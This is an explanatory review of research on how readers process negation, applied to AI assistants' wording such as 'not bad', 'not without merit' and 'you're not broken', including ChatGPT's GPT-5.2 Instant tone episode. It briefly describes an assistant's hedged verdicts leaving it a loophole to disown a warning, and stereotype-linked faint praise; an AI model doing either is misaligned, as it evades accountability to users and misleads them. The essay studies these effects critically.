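Wason suspected that experiments had made denials look harder than they are by testing denials of things nobody would have thought, which people seldom make. For *The contexts of plausible denial* (1965), he showed participants eight numbered circles, seven of one colour and one of another, and had them complete sentences about the circles. If seven were red and one was blue, people were quicker to deny that the blue circle was red than to deny that one of the red circles was blue. People who see seven red circles expect the eighth to be red, so denying that it is red corrects a plausible mistake.

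Some of the best-known evidence for the two-step account has the weakness Wason identified, because it relies on sentences that hardly anyone would have a reason to say. In 1983 Fischler and colleagues compared sentences such as "A robin is not a tree" and "A robin is not a bird". People can find the true one harder to evaluate, supposedly because they first imagine that a robin is a tree.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) varied both whether a denial was true and whether it was a natural thing to say. For example, it is natural to say that red wine in moderation isn't bad for you, because people have some reason to wonder whether it is. It is unnatural to say that a baby rabbit's fur isn't hard. They recorded the N400, an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is harder to fit into what came before. In the natural denials,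 a word that made the sentence false produced a larger N400 than one that made it true, just as in affirmative sentences, so readers had taken "not" into account by the time they reached that word. In the unnatural denials, the two kinds of word produced similar responses.

Tian, Breheny and Ferguson (2010) argued that readers interpret a sentence by working out which question it answers. "Jane didn't cook the spaghetti", read on its own, raises the question of whether she cooked it, so the reader thinks of cooked spaghetti. "It was Jane who didn't cook the spaghetti" takes for granted that somebody left it uncooked and raises the question of who. People responded faster to a picture of cooked spaghetti after the first sentence, and to one of uncooked spaghetti after the second. Both sentences contain the same negation, so the word "not" can't be what makes readers think of the denied state.

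The two-step account can explain why context reduces the delay. If the conversation has already put the denied idea in the reader's mind, the first step is finished before the sentence begins. That would explain Wason's result with the circles. The spaghetti result is harder to explain this way, because no story came before each sentence to introduce the denied idea. Readers probably go through the two steps with bare denials, but negation doesn't seem to require them.

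These findings give a psychological basis for distinguishing licensed from unlicensed negation in assistants' replies. The user with the slow computer should need little or no extra effort to read "the bottleneck is the disk, not the processor" if the processor is already in question. Otherwise, the user has to work out why the processor was mentioned. Nobody has measured how long readers take to read the unlicensed negations that Peng and colleagues found.

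### What readers remember of a denial

A half-second delay is harmless if the reader ends up with the right idea. Mayo and colleagues studied whether readers retain that idea. They compared two ways a reader might store a denial. In one, which they call fusion, the reader recodes "not guilty" as "innocent". In the other, called schema-plus-tag, the reader stores "guilty" with a separate tag meaning "not", and can later forget the tag.

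They expected the choice to depend on whether the denied word has a ready opposite, so they selected traits by asking people to name opposites. Pairs such as "tidy" and "messy" qualified if more than 80% of people gave each word as the opposite of the other. Traits such as "responsible", "adventurous" and "romantic" qualified as having no ready opposite if more than 80% either couldn't think of an opposite or just put "not" in front of the word.

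In the main experiment, 224 students read descriptions in Hebrew, such as "Tom is not a tidy person", and judged whether a behaviour fitted each one. They were faster with behaviours that fitted the meaning of the denial when the trait had a ready opposite, but faster with behaviours that fitted the denied trait when it had none. They understood the denials in both cases, and about 95% of judgments were correct.

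After five minutes of word puzzles, the students took a surprise memory test. They saw each person's name with two of the behaviours, one that fitted the original description and one that contradicted it, and had to write down the description.

| Description they had read | Recalled with its meaning reversed | Of which lost the negation |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, ready opposite ("warm") | 9% | – |
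| Affirmative, no ready opposite ("responsible") | 6% | – |
| Negated, ready opposite ("not warm") | 17% | 14% |
| Negated, no ready opposite ("not responsible") | 38% | 38% |

The answers also showed signs of recoding. Readers replaced 13% of the denials that had a ready opposite with the opposite word, such as "cold" for "not warm", which kept the meaning.

The figures for negated descriptions combine sentences that contained the word "not" with sentences that a red background marked as false. The results for "not" alone are more relevant to assistants, which deny things in words, and they show a larger difference. Students lost the negation 45% of the time when the trait had no ready opposite and 10% of the time when it had one. The likeliest explanation is that they remembered the trait, forgot whether there had been a "not", and assumed that there hadn't. Guessing at random would also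 give a rate close to 45%, but then they would have added a "not" to the affirmative descriptions just as often, and they did that only 6% of the time.

Several features of the experiment could make the rate higher than it would be for an assistant's reader. The students encountered each description three times among many similar ones, and one of the two reminders in the memory test was a behaviour that fitted the denied trait. Mayo and colleagues also note that Hebrew has no prefixes like "un-" or "dis-", which might encourage its speakers to remember a negated concept as the concept plus a separate "not". And none of the denials came with a description of what the person was like instead.

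People who deny something can also form a false memory or weaken a true one, depending on what they saw beforehand. In an experiment by Fiedler and colleagues that Mayo and colleagues describe, people watched a video of an apartment and correctly said that certain objects weren't in it. Twenty minutes later, they wrongly recognised those objects more often than absent ones that nobody had asked about. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) found that people remember less about something they have seen after correctly answering "no" to a question about it than after answering "yes".

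### Does "it's not X, it's Y" leave X in the reader's mind?

In April 2026, The Conversation published an article applying this research to AI writing by Joshua Gonzales, a doctoral student in management at the University of Guelph in Canada. Gonzales (2026), in *Slanguage*, uses examples from LinkedIn, such as "This isn't marketing, it's a movement". He argues that readers process "marketing" first and store it with a mental sticky note that reads "not this", which may soon fall off. Boing Boing's *Why the "It's not X, it's Y" AI tic backfires* made the stronger claim that the sentence makes readers remember marketing. It also described Gonzales as a linguistics scholar.

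Gonzales relies on three psychological studies, one of which, from 2003, appears to be Kaup and Zwaan's. Gonzales reports that the denied concept stayed in readers' minds at first, and that they needed more time and a supportive context to move past it. But after only a second and a half, how available the concept was depended on the situation in the story, so the study gives no reason to expect "marketing" to stay in mind once the reader has understood the sentence.

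In Daniel Wegner's 1987 experiment, people who were instructed not to think about a white bear mentioned it more than once a minute while trying to suppress the thought. They had to keep up that effort, whereas a reader of "This isn't marketing" has no reason to and can think about marketing freely or forget it. Gonzales's description of each LinkedIn post as "a new instruction not to think about the thing" is therefore an analogy.

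The third study, by Mayo and colleagues, is the strongest support for Gonzales's argument. He reports correctly that people lost the negation more than a third of the time when the denied concept had no clear alternative, and he is right that "marketing" has no ready opposite. But the sentence goes on to provide an alternative, "a movement", which the students who forgot the "not" didn't have. To avoid being misled by a denial, Mayo and colleagues advise looking for a positive description of what is the case. By that advice, "not X, it's Y" is safer than "not X".

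In his closing comparison, Gonzales again leaves out the affirmative half of the sentence. He says readers of "I am a movement builder" store "movement builder", while readers of "This isn't marketing" store "marketing". A fair test would compare "This is a movement" with "This isn't marketing, it's a movement".

No study described here ran that comparison, but MacDonald and Just's sentences come close, because each affirmed one noun and denied another. The denied noun was less available to readers than the affirmed one. When a sentence denies X and immediately affirms Y, the reader can remember Y instead of having to construct a replacement for X.

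Y should help readers more when it rules X out. A reader who remembers that the disk was slowing a computer down can work out that the processor was fine, because a slow computer usually has one main bottleneck. But "a movement" doesn't rule out "marketing", since a company can use a movement as marketing, and in the sleep example "a signal" doesn't rule out "a disorder". A reader might remember both halves of such a sentence and forget the "not". This is a prediction from Mayo and colleagues' results that still needs testing.

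Gonzales's remedy is to "say what it is". That suits unlicensed denials, which deny something the reader hadn't thought of. It could be bad advice when the reader already believes the thing being denied. Someone who is about to buy a faster processor may read "the bottleneck is the disk" and conclude that the computer needs a faster disk as well. Weil, Schul and Mayo argue in *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation* that some corrections need the denial.

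An experiment on assistants' replies could settle much of this. Participants would read a user's question that either raises X or doesn't, followed by a reply that contains "not X", "not X, it's Y" or only Y, with other sentences added to keep the lengths equal. The researchers would time the reading and, a day later, test recall and ask what each participant believes about X. Developers would learn the most from the questions that don't raise X. If people who read "not X, it's Y" were more likely to believe X the next day than people who read only Y, the phrasing would have given them a mistaken idea.

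## What "not bad" tells a reader compared with "good"

When an assistant calls a user's business plan "not bad" without saying more, the user has to work out how good the assistant thinks the plan is. Linguists have argued about this kind of understatement, called litotes, for a century, and psychologists have measured what people take it to mean. The psychologists' experiments used sentences written by researchers, mostly about people and everyday objects, and none tested an assistant's reply.

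### Opposites with a middle

Fraenkel and Schul (2008), in *The meaning of negated adjectives*, start from a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. Two words are contradictories if exactly one of them must apply, as with a door that is open or closed. Contraries can't both apply, but neither has to, since coffee can be neither hot nor cold. "Good" and "bad" are contraries because a plan can be mediocre. Denying a word implies its opposite only if the two are contradictories, so "not bad", taken literally, covers everything from mediocre to superb.

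Whether a pair of opposites has a middle ground depends partly on the standard for each word. *The Interpretation of Relative and Absolute Adjectives Under Negation* (Alexandropoulou and Gotzner, 2024) distinguishes relative adjectives from absolute ones. The standard for a relative adjective such as "large" shifts with the comparison, and the standards for "large" and "small" can lie some way apart. An absolute adjective such as "dirty" has a fixed standard. Any dirt at all makes a thing dirty, so a thing that isn't dirty is clean. "Good" is relative, since a good plan for a school project may be a poor one to show a bank.

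"Not without merit" has a more definite literal meaning than "not bad", but it is a weaker claim. It means that a plan has at least some merit, so one sensible paragraph in the plan would be enough to make it true.

### Why a writer would choose the longer form

People rarely take "not bad" only literally. They ask why the writer used two words when one would do, and linguists disagree about what readers conclude.

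Laurence Horn bases his account in *A Natural History of Negation* (1989) on the assumption that speakers try to say as much as they can and no more than they must. "Good" is shorter and more informative than "not bad", and nobody needs tact to call a plan good. A listener who hears "not bad" therefore concludes that "good" wasn't quite true, and takes the speaker to mean something in the middle of the scale. Speakers do have a reason to avoid "bad", which might hurt someone, so a listener who hears "not good" allows for tact and understands something close to "bad". Linguists use the term "negative strengthening" for this shift towards the opposite.

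Krifka's *Negated antonyms* (2007) explains the same phrases without appealing to politeness. In his view, whatever isn't bad is literally good, although nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. To be sure of being understood, speakers keep "good" and "bad" for clear cases and use the longer phrases near the boundary. "Not bad" then means somewhat good, and "not good" means somewhat bad.

Horn's account puts the business plan in the middle, and Krifka's puts it slightly above. According to Horn, "not good" should also be closer to "bad" than "not bad" is to "good", while Krifka's account makes the two distances equal. Ruytenbeek, Verheyen and Spector (2017), in *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym*, brought Krifka's prediction closer to Horn's by assuming that a negative word such as "bad" already contains a hidden negation. "Not bad" then has two negations, and the extra complexity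 should push its meaning further from "good".

Alexandropoulou and Gotzner tested these predictions in two online experiments with 60 people each. Participants read, for example, what a well-informed speaker had said about several rooms, then rated each room's size from 1 to 5. For relative adjectives, the ratings were lopsided in the way Horn predicted: "not large" overlapped heavily with "small", while "not small" stayed further from "large". Absolute adjectives such as "clean" and "dirty" showed no reliable difference of this kind (p = 0.17). Horn's explanation fits both results because it requires a middle ground between the two adjectives for the listener to settle on. The hidden-negation version predicts lopsided ratings in both experiments, so the second result counts against it. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because many of the absolute items described things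 that people expect to be clean, such as hospitals, which could have raised the ratings for "not clean" and hidden a difference.

The experiments also included extreme words, which fit Horn's account less well. Both "not gigantic" and "not tiny" received mainly middling ratings. If evaluations work the same way, a user who reads that a plan is "not brilliant" may form much the same opinion of it as one who reads that it is "not terrible".

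Stacked negatives such as "not unreasonable" have drawn the most scorn. George Orwell wanted to ridicule them out of use with a sentence that begins, "A not unblack dog was chasing a not unsmall rabbit". His joke works only if the two negatives cancel. Tessler and Franke (2020), in *Not unreasonable*, argue that they usually don't, because a listener can't be sure what each negative word means. "Unhappy" might mean merely "not happy", or it might mean "miserable". If it means "not happy", then "not unhappy" just means "happy", and the listener doubts that a speaker would choose the longer phrase to say so. But "not unhappy" can also mean "not miserable", which leaves open that the person is less than happy.

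In their experiments, which had 995 participants in all, people rated "not unhappy" below "happy". Most ratings were mildly positive, but some people read such phrases as criticism, taking "not dishonest", for example, to mean less than honest. In the last experiment, 37 people rated phrases of this type alongside simpler related ones. About 14% of the ratings for the "not unhappy" type were below the middle of the scale, 11% were at the middle, and about three-quarters were above it. Nobody in the experiment rated "not without merit", but it also combines two negatives, so these are the closest figures for it.

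How readers interpret a phrase also depends on the other phrases in view. People who read "unhappy" and "not happy" on separate occasions gave them the same ratings. When the two appeared side by side, readers rated "unhappy" as clearly worse (d = 0.65, where d is the difference divided by a measure of how much ratings vary, and 0.5 counts as medium). An assistant's reply often puts several verdicts side by side, so a user who reads that the marketing section is "good" and the budget is "not bad" may see a bigger gap than if the budget's verdict had come alone.

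### How the interpretation forms

The experiment in which people briefly wavered after reading "not" comes from *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024). Its 78 online participants read phrases such as "really good", "not good" and "really not good" one word at a time and placed each phrase on a scale from 1 to 10, while the computer recorded the cursor's path. The adjectives came from six pairs of opposites, including "good" and "bad", "fast" and "slow", and "hot" and "cold".

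After affirmative phrases, the cursor moved towards the adjective's side of the scale from about 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, and it stayed there. After negated phrases such as "not good", it first moved towards the adjective's side, in this case "good", between 450 and 580 milliseconds. It turned towards the opposite side only from 700 milliseconds.

People left the cursor nearer the middle of the scale for negated phrases than for the plain opposite, so they rated "not bad" as less positive than "good". The cursor's final position also varied more for negated phrases. Negation accounted for half of the variation in this spread that other factors didn't explain (partial η² = 0.50).

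Participants in this experiment received feedback after each answer, which could have taught them where to put "not good". Zuanazzi and colleagues therefore repeated it with 55 new people and no feedback on meaning. The cursor again moved towards the adjective first, between 400 and 650 milliseconds, but did not turn until 910 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second later than before. The extra spread also shrank, to a partial η² of 0.22. For someone judging an assistant, the final positions matter more than the early movement towards the adjective, which is over in less than a second.

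A third experiment used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while 26 people read similar phrases. Using the recordings for affirmative phrases, the researchers trained a program to classify the last word as "low", such as "bad" or "quiet", or "high", such as "good" or "loud". They then applied it to negated phrases. The program classified the words correctly more often than chance at various points between 130 and 550 milliseconds. If "not" turned "good" into "bad" in the brain, it would have classified them the wrong way round. A second version, trained on both kinds of phrase, was less accurate for negated phrases than for affirmative ones during a 60-millisecond window. Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that negation weakens the representation of "good" without inverting it. They also found more activity after "not" in a frequency band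 that researchers associate with holding back an action.

The brain recordings are weaker evidence than the mouse paths about what "not good" finally means to people. Coopmans and colleagues point out that "good" is the same word in both phrases, so we should expect some similarity in the brain's response. The program also could no longer tell low words from high ones after about 560 milliseconds, and people in the mouse experiments turned towards the opposite later than that. The recordings therefore cover the time when people were still leaning towards the adjective.

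### "Not good" goes further than "not bad"

Several experiments have found the lopsided pattern that Horn described, which Colston (1999) summarized in the title *"Not Good" Is "Bad", but "Not Bad" Is Not "Good"*. However, a 2005 study by Giora and colleagues found mostly symmetrical interpretations. Fraenkel and Schul measured the pattern in three ways, and their figures give the best idea of its size.

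In the first experiment, 31 Hebrew speakers rated how similar a negated word was to its opposite, from 0 (entirely different) to 20 (identical). Pairs of contradictories such as "not alive" and "dead" averaged 17.0, and pairs of contraries averaged 10.8. Among the contraries, the average was one point higher when the negated word was the usual, generally positive one (11.3, as in "not hot" compared with "cold") than when it was the other one (10.3, as in "not cold" compared with "hot").

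In the second experiment, 20 people coloured part of a scale, such as the part from "rich" to "not rich" on a scale from "rich" to "poor". For contraries, they coloured an average of 54% of the scale when going from "rich" to "not rich", and 51% when going from "poor" to "not poor". Both negated phrases were therefore close to the middle of the scale, with "not rich" about four points out of 100 on the "poor" side and "not poor" about one point on the "rich" side. This difference is small, but its reported effect size is very large (d = 2.34) because nearly everyone showed it.

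People usually meet such phrases when making a decision, so the third experiment put them in short descriptions. Eighty students read, for example, about a gardener who was "thorough", "not careless", "not thorough" or "careless", and rated from 0 to 20 how willing they were to hire the person. These are the averages for the eight pairs of contraries.

| Wording | Example | Average willingness |
|---|---|---|
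| Positive word | "thorough" | 15.9 |
| Negated negative | "not careless" | 15.0 |
| Negated positive | "not thorough" | 9.4 |
| Negative word | "careless" | 9.2 |

Replacing a positive word with litotes lowered willingness by 0.9 points, about 13% of the distance between the positive and the negative word. By that measure, "not careless" was much closer to "thorough" than the first two experiments suggest. People may pay more attention to the difference when comparing two phrases directly than when deciding whether to hire a gardener. The effect varied widely between cases. "Not ugly" scored 3.8 points below "pretty" in a description of a possible date, while "not impassive" scored 2.9 points above "sensitive". Only about 20 people read each version, and the lopsided pattern appeared in the averages but wasn't statistically reliable in this experiment. A developer who wants to know whether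 "not bad" matters to users should therefore ask them what they would do, as well as what they think the phrase means.

### Politeness, power and loopholes

If "not good" means "bad" because speakers are being tactful, the effect should be stronger when they have more reason to be tactful. Gotzner and Mazzarella (2021), in *Face Management and Negative Strengthening*, tested this with 60 English speakers and 20 pairs of adjectives. In one item, a boss asks an employee about a work schedule, and the employee replies, "Your schedule is not fair." Participants rated what the speaker meant on a scale from 1 ("fair") to 7 ("unfair"). Other versions made the speaker the more powerful person or changed the reply to "not unfair".

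As expected, people interpreted negated positive words ("not good") as closer to their opposites than negated negative words ("not bad"). They also interpreted both kinds of phrase as closer to the opposite when a subordinate said them than when a boss did. The speaker's power had about the same effect on both kinds. If politeness were the reason, power should affect only negated positive words, because an employee doesn't need to be tactful when calling a schedule fair. A second experiment compared close friends with people who had just met, and found no overall effect of social distance. In both experiments, the difference between negated positive and negated negative words was larger among women than men, but this comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

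Tact towards the listener doesn't fully explain these results. The experiments can't show whether users see an assistant as a subordinate, an expert or neither. If they see it as a subordinate, they may read its "not bad" as closer to "good" than they would a bank manager's.

Gotzner and Scontras (2024), in *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication*, consider two other motives. Speakers may prefer positive words, even negated ones, a tendency known as the Pollyanna principle. Or they may want a loophole, since someone who said that Mary is "not happy" can later deny having said that she is sad.

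A loophole should be easiest to use when a word is subjective, because people can disagree about whether Mary is sad without either being wrong. Gotzner and Scontras had 60 people rate the subjectivity of adjectives, and compared the ratings with an earlier set of interpretations from 140 people. The more subjective a positive word was, the further people shifted the meaning of its negation towards the opposite (r = 0.54). Negative words showed no such relation (r = −0.11). The result held with a second measure of subjectivity. But because it rests on only 20 pairs of adjectives, subjectivity could account for anything from under 1% to about 60% of the differences among the positive words.

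"Realistic" is a subjective word, so a user who reads that a sales forecast is "not very realistic" will probably take it to mean "unrealistic". But the phrasing leaves the assistant a loophole if the forecast comes true, because the assistant never quite said that it wouldn't. The assistant need not have intended this, since a model could have learned the phrasing from people who wanted a loophole. The user would still receive a serious warning that is easy to dismiss.

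### Different words for the same fact

Litotes changes both wording and meaning, so their effects are hard to separate, whereas valence framing changes only the wording. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) compared the labels "75% lean" and "25% fat" on minced beef. People judged the "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference was smaller among those who had tasted it. Levin and Gaeth attributed this to people averaging the label with whatever else they know, so that the label counts for less once they have evidence of their own.

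An assistant frames a fact this way when it writes that eight of a plan's ten assumptions hold up, or that two don't. By Levin and Gaeth's reasoning, the choice of wording should matter most to users who can't check the assumptions themselves. These users are also the most likely to have asked for an opinion.

The beef labels show a bias, because equal facts should lead to equal judgments, but judging "good" and "not bad" differently isn't necessarily a bias. Kamoen, Mos and Dekker (2015) studied such wording in online hotel reviews and summed up their result in the title *A hotel that is not bad isn't good*. Readers who think less of a "not bad" hotel may have understood the reviewer correctly. To find out whether litotes misleads people, a researcher has to know what the writer meant as well as what the reader understood.

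The wording can also affect what people think of the writer and what they do next. *How the doc should (not) talk* (Burgers, Beukeboom and Sparks, 2012) compared plain words with negations when doctors break bad news, and measured patients' immediate responses and their intention to follow medical advice. An assistant's users similarly choose whether to act on its advice after a discouraging verdict. A study that measured only how they rate the plan would miss that choice.

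### What a denial suggests about the writer's expectations

People tend to deny what somebody might have expected, so "The plan is not bad" can suggest that the writer expected a bad one. Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus (2010) studied this in descriptions of people and called it the negation bias. Their participants used more negations for behaviour that went against a stereotype. For example, they would be more likely to call a person "not stupid" rather than "smart" if the person belonged to a group stereotyped as stupid. Readers inferred from the negations that the writer held the stereotype, and they attributed the behaviour less to the person's character.

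Wang, Sommerauer and Bloem (2025), in *The Negation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested eight language models for the same tendency. They wrote affirmative and negated sentences that either fitted a stereotype or went against it, and measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a sentence is closer to the model's predictions. The models that generate text one token at a time, as chat assistants do, showed the bias. The researchers found no evidence of it in encoder models, which analyse text rather than write it.

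Perplexity measures how probable a sentence written by someone else is under a model, not how often an assistant produces such sentences after preference training. A researcher could easily measure that frequency by sending an assistant the same business plan many times, changing only the description of its owner, and counting how often the verdict is "good" and how often it is "not bad". If the assistant called the plan "not bad" more often when the owner was a teenager or a refugee than when the owner was a consultant, it would be passing on a low expectation through its praise.

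### One business plan, three verdicts

Suppose a user asks an assistant for an honest opinion of a plan to open a bicycle repair shop, and the reply contains one of three sentences: "This is a good plan", "This is not a bad plan" or "This plan is not without merit". The table lists what the accounts and findings predict for this case, though none of the studies tested its prediction on assistants' replies.

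| Outcome | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred rating | "Not bad" falls short of "good". | Zuanazzi and colleagues; Fraenkel and Schul; Kamoen and colleagues |
| Inferred rating | "Not bad" means neither good nor bad. | Horn's account, which Alexandropoulou and Gotzner mostly support |
| Inferred rating | "Not bad" means somewhat good. | Krifka |
| Inferred rating | "Not bad" comes closer to "good" if users see the assistant as a subordinate. | Gotzner and Mazzarella |
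| Spread | Users disagree more about "not bad" than about "good". | Zuanazzi and colleagues |
| Spread | Most users take "not without merit" as mild praise, and a minority take it as criticism. | Tessler and Franke, from "not unhappy" |
| Decision | Users are slightly less willing to go ahead after "not bad" than after "good". | Fraenkel and Schul |
| Impression of the assistant | It had expected a worse plan. | Beukeboom and colleagues, from descriptions of people |

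The prediction about spread matters most in practice. If one user reads "not bad" as a recommendation and another reads it as a polite refusal, the assistant has given them different advice in the same words. The phrase would work well if everyone took it to mean six out of ten. "Not without merit" is riskier, because its literal meaning rules out so little and some readers expect such phrases to hide a criticism.

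How a user reads "not bad" may depend on what they said beforehand. Fraenkel and Schul suggest that people take a negated word to mean something closer to its opposite when they expected the word itself to apply. Colston's results with human participants fit this suggestion, at least for negative words such as "bad". If the user wrote, "I know this is probably terrible", then "it's not bad" should come closer to "good" than it would if nobody had raised the possibility. Fraenkel and Schul also suggest that listeners allow for modesty when people describe their own work, though they knew of no test of this. If so, users might take "not bad" as higher praise when an assistant says it about a draft it has just written than when it says it about the user's plan.

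A developer could test whether "not bad" misleads users by having the assistant score many plans out of ten and then describe each one in a sentence. Other people would read only the sentences and guess the scores. If the "not bad" plans had scored about six and readers guessed about six, changing the phrase to "good" would make the assistant less accurate. If they had scored eight, the same as the "good" ones, "not bad" would be giving those users a point or two less encouragement than they deserved.

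Even when "not bad" is accurate, "fairly good" may be plainer. Paradis and Willners, in *Antonymy and negation* (2006), found that Swedish speakers interpreted a negated adjective much as they interpreted its opposite with a word like "fairly" in front. "Fairly good" would then rate a user's plan about the same as "not bad", without suggesting that it might have been bad. A reason would help more than either phrase, because the user could then judge how good the plan is. For example, the assistant could say, "The costs add up, but you'd need twelve repairs a day to cover the rent."

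## Reassurance that denies a fault, such as "you're not broken"

"You're not broken" has a clear and kind literal meaning, but in early 2026 it became a well-known example of what people disliked about ChatGPT. This section quotes replies from ChatGPT, but the experiments it describes all tested words that people wrote or spoke.

### The GPT-5.2 Instant episode

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's release page, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), shows both models' replies to a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2's reply begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then describes the city's dating scene, lists four things that may be going wrong for the user, and adds that none of them makes the user unlovable.

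OpenAI called the opening statement unnecessary and unhelpful. It said GPT-5.2's tone could feel "cringe" because the model was sometimes overbearing or made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new model would make fewer such pronouncements and use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

Judging by the sample reply, the change was smaller than that suggests, because GPT-5.3 still denies a fault three times. The reply begins by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually not because something is wrong with them. A later heading is "You might not be the problem", and the list of causes ends with "Not a personal failure." The word "broken" is gone, and the first denial is now about people in general, so the user has less reason to think that the assistant has formed an opinion of them. OpenAI published figures for the new model's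 factual accuracy but none for its tone, so it is not known how often either model denies a fault.

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026) reports that Reddit users felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less 'cringe' with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) describes a growing number of complaints about an overbearing manner. Hall's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* reports that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes. The complaints prove that the tone put some people off, but they don't show how common that reaction was, because users who felt comforted had little reason to post. Those who complained were also objecting to several habits at once, including instructions to calm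 down.

### How denying a fault can suggest it

"The train was not late this morning" is a more natural remark when the train is usually late. Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2019), in *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance*, use this example to explain why a denial can reveal what the speaker expected. When a user reads "you're not broken", the same reasoning has four steps:

1. The user assumes that the assistant had a reason to include the sentence.
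2. The sentence is informative only if somebody might have thought the user was broken.
3. If the user never suggested it, the likeliest candidate is the assistant.
4. The user looks back at their own message for whatever gave that impression.

A user can believe the denial and still reach the fourth step.

A user who has just written "I feel broken" can see why the reply denies it, because they raised the idea themselves. But if a user asks how to fix a spreadsheet formula and the reply starts, "You're not stupid," nothing in the question explains the denial, so the user may conclude that the question looked stupid. The San Francisco user falls between these cases. Asking "why can't I" invites explanations that include the user's own behaviour, so "it's not just you" answers something the question raised, but "broken" is far harsher than anything the question implied.

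A user may infer from "you're not broken" that their message looked troubled, and the strength of that inference depends on when they think the assistant writes the phrase. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that their message looked troubled, and that the assistant writes the phrase to 25% of people whose messages look troubled and to 5% of everyone else. After reading it, they should raise the chance to (0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 36%. If they think the assistant writes it to everybody, the chance stays at 10%. Someone new to chatbots is therefore more likely to take the phrase personally than someone who knows it from memes, who may find it irritating without feeling accused.

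The negation bias gives readers some reason to make this inference. Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues found the bias among 693 speakers of English, Dutch, Hungarian, Finnish and Serbian. Leading questions may work similarly. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argued in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people who hear a leading question assume the questioner had evidence for what it implies.

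### Headlines that deny a charge

In 1981, Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published the best-known test of this kind of denial. Participants read newspaper headlines about people they didn't know, then gave their impressions of those people. One headline linked a man to the Mafia, another asked whether he had such links, another denied it, and a neutral one reported his arrival in the city. The direct accusation did the most damage, and the question did nearly as much. The denial did less but still left a worse impression than the neutral headline. In a review of research on rumours, Kapferer notes that innuendo had an effect even when it came from a source with little credibility.

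A denial can also make a place seem more dangerous. In the two studies in *Rape Rumors*, participants read headlines and short articles about an unfamiliar college, which presented a rise in sexual assaults as a fact, a rumour or a denied rumour. Those who read the denial worried more about crime at the college than a control group did, but less than those told the rise was a fact.

*Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!*, another headline study, examined the boomerang effect, in which a statement moves opinion in the opposite direction. Its title is a denial of something hardly anyone had considered. Participants rated the plausibility of 24 statements, first on their own and then with a newspaper named as the source. The changes in their ratings were related to how informative the statements were. This fits the second step above, since denying something nobody believes would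 be uninformative unless there were some doubt about it.

These experiments probably exaggerate the effect that "you're not broken" has on how users see themselves. Someone who reads a headline about a stranger has no other information, whereas users know far more about their own lives than the assistant does. Levin and Gaeth found that the "lean" label on minced beef mattered less to people who had tasted the meat, and self-knowledge could similarly weaken the effect of a denial. Self-knowledge offers less protection to users who already suspect that something is wrong with them. Users also can't learn from it what the assistant thinks of them, so they could still feel judged.

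### Negatively worded comfort in medicine

Doctors and nurses have long comforted patients with sentences that name what the patient fears. *Can words hurt?* (Lang et al., 2005) reviewed 159 videos of patients undergoing procedures guided by medical imaging. It noted each time staff used words for pain or other unpleasant experiences, either to warn the patient beforehand or sympathise afterwards, and compared this with the patients' own ratings from 0 to 10.

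Patients who were warned in negative terms reported more pain (p < 0.05) and more anxiety (p < 0.001). Those offered sympathy in negative terms reported more anxiety (p < 0.05) but not more pain. The patients came from a randomised trial of relaxation by self-hypnosis, but the trial did not randomise the wording. Staff may have given more warnings before the most painful procedures, and more sympathy to patients who looked frightened. The researchers called for randomised trials of what staff say. The study also covers negative words in general, so it can't separate the effect of "this will hurt" from that of "this won't hurt".

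Two German experiments come closer to testing reassurance by denial. *Nocebo Effects on Muscular Performance* (Zech, Seemann and colleagues, 2019) measured how hard 46 healthy volunteers could push one arm upwards after hearing various sentences. *Time-Dependent Negative Effects of Verbal and Non-verbal Suggestions in Surgical Patients* (Zech, Schrödinger and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with 45 people awaiting surgery. The table gives median strength as a percentage of each person's baseline.

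| Group | "You don't need to be afraid. Don't worry." | A promise to stay with the patient until the procedure had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Patients, several days before surgery | 92.3% | 101.5% |
| Patients, the evening before surgery | 91.4% | 100.0% |

Neither sentence had a reliable effect on the volunteers. The patients became about 8% weaker after the denial and no weaker after the promise of company. Their average anxiety was above the clinically relevant level, so many of them had a real fear for the denial to address, but it still didn't help by this measure.

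The researchers suggest that "worry" and "afraid" have associations too strong for a negation to neutralise. That explanation looks incomplete, because in the experiment with volunteers, the volunteers' strength was 102.0% of baseline after a list of ten words that included "pain" and "death". Frightening words alone evidently don't reduce strength, at least in people who have no operation coming up.

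The second sentence also promises company and a successful procedure, which could explain the difference in results. Tone of voice could have played a part too, because one examiner tested all the patients, they heard the sentences face to face, and the team had decided in advance which versions it expected to be harmful. Arm strength is also an indirect measure of comfort. None of these studies tested a sentence that denies a fault in the person, as "You're not broken" does. "You don't need to be afraid" only denies a reason for fear.

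Research on children having injections and blood tests suggests that comfort can also fail because the child takes it as a sign that the parent is afraid. McMurtry, Chambers and colleagues (2010), in *When "Don't Worry" Communicates Fear*, filmed 100 children aged five to ten having blood taken with a parent present. The children then watched clips of their own parent and rated the parent as more frightened when reassuring them than when distracting them. The result was the same with 12 clips of an actor playing a parent, in which the researchers controlled the face, voice and words.

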